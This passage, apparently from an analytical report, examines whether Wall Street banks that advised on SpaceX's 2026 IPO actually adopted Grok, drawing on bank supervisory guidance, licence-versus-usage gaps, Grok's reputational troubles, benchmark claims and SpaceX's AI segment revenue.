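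There is no known report that Anthropic required its advisers to buy Claude, but it did impose other unusual conditions. *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams, Six-Month Rival Bans* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that the company had told some of its 22 underwriters to put no more than four people on the deal, barred senior bankers from working with its AI rivals for six months, and tracked which pages of its documents they viewed.

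The six-month ban could be costly for a bank. OpenAI was considering a listing in 2027, and a bank that had put its best technology bankers on Anthropic's offering might not be able to use them to compete for OpenAI's. But the ban protected Anthropic's secrets, an ordinary reason to restrict an adviser, and brought Anthropic no revenue.

Reuters' sources were describing the deal's strangest conditions, so they would probably have mentioned a compulsory Claude subscription if they had known of one. Anthropic also had less reason to require one, because businesses were already its main customers. Grok had few business customers in April, so having Wall Street banks as customers was far more useful to SpaceX than it would have been to Anthropic.

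## Grok in banks and other businesses, April to December 2026

Wall Street banks would help Grok as customers in the long term only if their staff used it, and there is little public evidence that they did. Reporters have named only one of the five lead banks, Morgan Stanley, as a Grok user. By early December 2026, none of SpaceX's advisers was publicly known to have renewed or cancelled a Grok subscription. SpaceX's AI revenue grew about ninefold between the first and third quarters, but largely because the company rented computing power to Grok's competitors.

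### What a bank does before staff can use an outside model

An American bank can use a chatbot without a regulator's permission, but it must follow binding rules on customer data and record keeping. It also works under supervisory guidance, which describes what bank examiners regard as good practice but isn't law.

The guidance on bank suppliers that applied throughout 2026 dates from June 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final guidance on third-party risk management* (2023) lists the stages covered, starting with planning, due diligence and contract negotiation. A bank considering Grok would first ask what it needed the product for, then look into SpaceX's security, finances and legal troubles, and negotiate who could see the bank's data and what would happen if the service failed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023), which supervises national banks, published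 the same guidance with a reminder that using a supplier doesn't reduce a bank's own responsibilities. The regulators proposed a replacement in September 2026 and were still accepting comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

A condition like the one Musk reportedly set would give a bank a reason to sign a contract before it had checked the product. The bank could do this without breaking any rule by keeping Grok switched off until the checks were finished, or by allowing it only for public information.

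Data protection is harder for an investment bank than for most companies. Federal rules require it to protect customers' personal information and to make suppliers do the same. It also has to keep confidential deal information away from its traders. A chatbot that searches internal files could expose that information to them if somebody sets up the permissions carelessly. Grok's supplier also competed with some of the banks' other clients. The same five banks worked on Anthropic's IPO later in the year, and Anthropic probably would not have wanted them to run its documents through a competitor's model, even with good encryption.

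On 17 April, two weeks after the Times report, regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on "model risk", the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty model. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank generally validates a model before first using it, including one it buys from a supplier that won't share the code. But a footnote excludes generative AI, which writes text or produces images, so the guidance doesn't cover Grok. The 2011 guidance had no such exception. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from the new guidance, and that regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

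Banks still had to test Grok, though. Under the footnote, they were to rely on their own risk management for tools that the guidance leaves out. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a similar point in May. A bank might give Grok 200 old contracts that its lawyers had already analysed and count the mistakes. It would have to repeat the test whenever SpaceX changed the model, which happened more than once in 2026.

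The SEC requires brokerages to keep their business communications, usually for at least three years. By 2024, regulators had fined Wall Street firms more than $2 billion because staff discussed business on WhatsApp and other apps that the firms didn't record. A bank would therefore want to log what its bankers asked Grok and what Grok wrote for clients.

In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework that covers all of these topics, including supplier risk, privacy, testing and documentation. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a presidential order. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the framework is for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks. Examiners are supposed to look harder at uses where a failure would do more damage. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory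 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank can classify a use by its consequences and the amount of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Under that approach, a bank would need fairly light controls to summarise public filings with Grok and heavy ones to let it approve loans.

### Buying licences and deploying them

A licence gives an employee the right to log in. To deploy Grok, a bank also has to connect Grok to its login system, decide which tasks and documents to allow, train people and watch for problems. A bank can buy licences in a day, but deployment often takes months and can stop at any stage.

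Suppose a bank buys 20,000 licences. Its security team approves a trial for 2,000 people, 1,200 of them log in at least once, and 300 still use Grok every week after three months. The bank can truthfully call itself a Grok customer with 20,000 licences, although only 1.5% are in regular use. These numbers are invented, but large gaps between purchase and use are common with office software.

SpaceX would receive the same subscription revenue whether 300 people used Grok or all 20,000 did. Idle licences would be more profitable in the first year, because answering questions uses expensive computers. Usage would matter at renewal, when a bank no longer needed a role in the IPO and could check how many people had logged in.

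Some banks had reportedly started integrating Grok by April, but they may have only added it to an internal portal. Several large banks already run portals where staff choose between models from different companies, so adding Grok would not require anyone to use it.

### Grok's reputation in spring 2026

In January, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened inquiries into X or xAI over sexualised images that users had made with Grok around the turn of the year. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X restricted the editing of real people's photographs in the middle of the month, but the investigations continued. Earlier, in July 2025, Grok's posts on X had included praise for Hitler.

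A bank's supplier check covers the supplier as well as the product. A bank might reasonably have argued that its analysts would use Grok for spreadsheets and contracts, with the image tools turned off, and that the trouble occurred on the public version, while xAI sold the business version with stronger controls. It would still have had to assess xAI itself. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the law it was applying to X, and a bank with offices in Frankfurt or Paris would have to consider what it would do if regulators restricted the service.

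Bank supervisors had become less likely to raise the scandal. On 10 April, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation published a final rule removing reputation risk from their supervision. In June, they and the Federal Reserve deleted references to it from a range of guidance, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FDIC, OCC, and Federal Reserve Announce Removal of Reputation Risk* (2026). Examiners could still ask whether Grok was secure or accurate, but a bank worried about being associated with the images would have had to act on its own judgement when it badly wanted to please Musk.

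On 22 April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because it was less effective than competing tools. Some xAI staff were using alternatives such as Anthropic's Claude for coding. If both reports are right, Musk was requiring banks to buy a product that some of his own engineers were reluctant to use.

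Bloomberg also relied on anonymous sources, and it described "some" engineers and "certain staffers", which could mean a few dozen people or several hundred. These employees reportedly judged Grok to be worse at the job, although they had good reason to prefer it if it was close. Use of competitors' products alone would be weaker evidence, because employees of AI companies often try them, sometimes to learn from them. The finding matters to banks because they employ tens of thousands of programmers, who are among the heaviest users of AI at work. It matters less to an investment banker who wants a summary of a prospectus, since a model can be weak at coding and adequate at reading documents.

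### New models and more salespeople

Grok became a stronger product after the IPO. SpaceX released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.7 in September, along with Grok Bot for Enterprise, the company version of its system for carrying out longer tasks. According to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026), Grok Bot splits a job among several AI agents that work in parallel and check one another's results. SpaceX doesn't appear to have released a successor to Grok 4.7 by early December.

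SpaceX reported that Grok 4.7 clearly beat Fable 5.1, then a leading Anthropic model, on a set of legal tasks from Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms. This is the most relevant result for IPO advisers. Grok also beat Fable on chip design, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat both. On coding, SpaceX emphasised that Grok 4.7 cost an average of $4.69 per completed task, less than Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

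These were SpaceX's own tests, and the coding comparison favoured Grok. The benchmark came from Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX had bought, and SpaceX ran the competing models at settings that put quality ahead of cost. Still, SpaceX's engineers had reportedly preferred Claude in April, and by September the company could make a serious case that Grok was competitive on some professional work. A bank that had tested Grok in the spring and put it aside would have had good reason to test it again.

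SpaceX also said that Grok 4.7 set records on tests of refusing malicious requests about biology and hacking. Banks would welcome the hacking result, but neither test covers sexualised images, which had damaged Grok's reputation the most.

The price for developers started at $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million of output, where a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Reading a 300-page prospectus of about 200,000 tokens and writing a two-page summary would cost roughly 40 cents. A bank paying only for what it used would need to do that almost 50 million times to spend $20 million. Agents use far more tokens than a simple summary does, so real bills can grow quickly. But a contract worth tens of millions of dollars makes commercial sense only if very many people use the software or it does long, complicated jobs.

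On 22 October, SpaceX announced a partner programme that gives companies training, tools and support for building products with Grok, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Enlists 130 Tech Leaders to Help Businesses Deploy Grok AI* (2026). Most large software companies sell through partners, because a consultant who already works inside a bank can handle the integration that the bank's own staff lack time for. The programme shows that SpaceX was investing in ordinary business sales. It also suggests that the IPO hadn't produced enough business customers by itself, although SpaceX would probably have wanted partners anyway.

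PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) described a late September launch that lets users connect Grok Bot to their bank accounts and use it as a financial assistant. The launch does not show that the banks themselves have adopted Grok, because the users are the banks' customers and a bank can appear in the service without having bought a Grok licence.

### Which of the advisers used Grok

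The best evidence that any of the advisers used Grok is still Bloomberg Law's report of 13 May, which named Morgan Stanley as an internal user of Grok alongside other models. Nobody has reported how many of the bank's staff had access, what they did with Grok, or whether they were still using it at the end of the year. There is no public evidence of Grok in use at Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup or Bank of America, at the law firms Gibson Dunn and Davis Polk, or at the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers.

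The five banks have been much more open about their other AI tools.

| Bank | AI tools it is publicly known to use | Public evidence of Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Assistants for financial advisers, built on OpenAI's models | Internal use reported in May |
| Goldman Sachs | GS AI Assistant, which offers several companies' models; agents developed with Anthropic | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | LLM Suite, a portal with models from OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
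| Citigroup | Stylus Workspaces, with models from Google and Anthropic | None |
| Bank of America | Erica for Employees, developed in-house | None |

Among the other advisers, Gibson Dunn has its own chatbot, ChatGD, and PricewaterhouseCoopers became OpenAI's largest business customer in 2024.

Banks don't announce every supplier, so the gaps in the last column don't prove that nobody else used Grok. But SpaceX had a strong incentive to name a bank as a satisfied customer, especially while it was recruiting partners, and bank executives like to talk about AI projects that go well. If thousands of Goldman bankers relied on Grok every day, somebody would probably have mentioned it publicly within eight months. Small trials or unused licences could more easily have gone unnoticed.

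The lack of news about renewals is even weaker evidence. If the banks signed one-year contracts in March or April 2026, they wouldn't have to decide whether to renew until spring 2027. With three-year contracts, they would have until 2029.

Grok's competitors also offered products for banks. On 10 September, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, which it had developed with Morgan Stanley. The product connects GPT-6 Astra to data from firms such as PitchBook and Crunchbase for investment bankers, and it might threaten the role of junior analysts (Lucy, 2026, *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*). OpenAI presented it as the only product big banks would need, and it competes with a similar one from Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*).

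Morgan Stanley, the one lead bank that reporters had identified as a Grok user, chose to develop a specialised product for its industry with OpenAI. It had worked with OpenAI since at least 2023, so the choice may reflect an old relationship more than a judgement on Grok. Banks can also use several models at once. It is still awkward for Grok that the bank whose staff had the best-documented access to it was evidently putting a lot of effort into a competitor's product.

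*How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) placed financial firms among the most aggressive adopters of AI in corporate America. By July, large American banks were using AI agents in trading, treasury and wealth management, according to *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026). BNN Bloomberg's *As Wall Street banks finance and adopt AI, risks mount* (2026) reported that they were also worried about security and about whether the spending would pay off. In October, PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) described the contest for Wall Street's technology budgets and named Grok's two competitors in its headline. The banks were buying plenty of AI, so an IPO contract may have given Grok a trial at the banks, but it couldn't keep better-established products out.

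Grok's figures among the wider public are also discouraging. Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, reported that Grok ranked fifth of seven major assistants by worldwide web visits in May, behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and had lost share over the previous quarter. Web visits exclude people who use Grok inside X or its app, and they are weak evidence of use by companies. Still, a bank choosing between suppliers would notice which products its new recruits already knew.

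### What SpaceX earned from AI after the listing

SpaceX's AI segment took in $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about three times its first-quarter revenue. Advertising brought in $367 million of that, and a category called AI solutions and infrastructure brought in the other $2.19 billion. According to Lange, the first phase of SpaceX's contracts to rent out computing power added $1.6 billion in the quarter.

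Subtracting the rent leaves about $590 million of revenue that came from neither advertising nor the new contracts. Grok subscriptions could have earned at most that much, and probably earned a good deal less, because the total also includes X subscriptions and sales to developers. If the banks together paid $100 million a year, which is the high assumption, they would have supplied $25 million, or about 4% of the total. At $30 million a year, they would have supplied a little over 1%.

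The segment, which SpaceX had renamed "Super Intelligence", had far higher revenue in the third quarter, at $7.56 billion. It overtook Starlink, which brought in most of the $5.25 billion of connectivity revenue. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, listed Grok, computing leases and the purchase of Cursor among the sources of the growth. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, after a loss of $143 million in the second quarter.

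No published figure separates subscriptions from the rest of that $7.56 billion. The best guide to the rent is Anthropic's contract, at $1.25 billion a month. If the full rate applied throughout the quarter, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's revenue. The other $3.8 billion or so would have included rent from Google and revenue from Cursor, advertising and all Grok and X subscriptions. Even if Grok's subscription revenue had doubled since the spring, the increase would be hard to see in the total.

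Anthropic's rent works out at about $41 million a day. A bank that spent $20 million a year on Grok would pay SpaceX less annually than Anthropic paid in 12 hours, and a bank that spent $50 million a year would pay the equivalent of about 29 hours of rent.

Musk also suggested on the August earnings call that training Grok would take a modest share of the computing power in SpaceX's data centres, perhaps 10%. That excludes the power needed to answer users' questions, so Grok's full share would be higher. But Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told investors on the same call that the company was expanding its capacity for Google and Anthropic as well as for Grok.

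The rental business is vulnerable because its main customers could leave. Google already runs its own data centres, and Lange warned that it and Anthropic might stop renting once they had built enough capacity. SpaceX's signed rental agreements came to $14.1 billion, slightly less than one year of payments from Anthropic alone at the full rate, so the total probably leaves out much of what the contracts could bring in, perhaps because the customers can end them early.

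SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings for the AI segment in the third quarter, more than twice the segment's revenue. The analyst Craig Moffett argued that the expansion needs customers from outside the technology industry, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Banks that paid for Grok and used it heavily would be such customers. SpaceX's quarterly filing didn't identify its AI customers' industries or give a figure for revenue from outside technology, so investors couldn't tell whether the company had found customers there.
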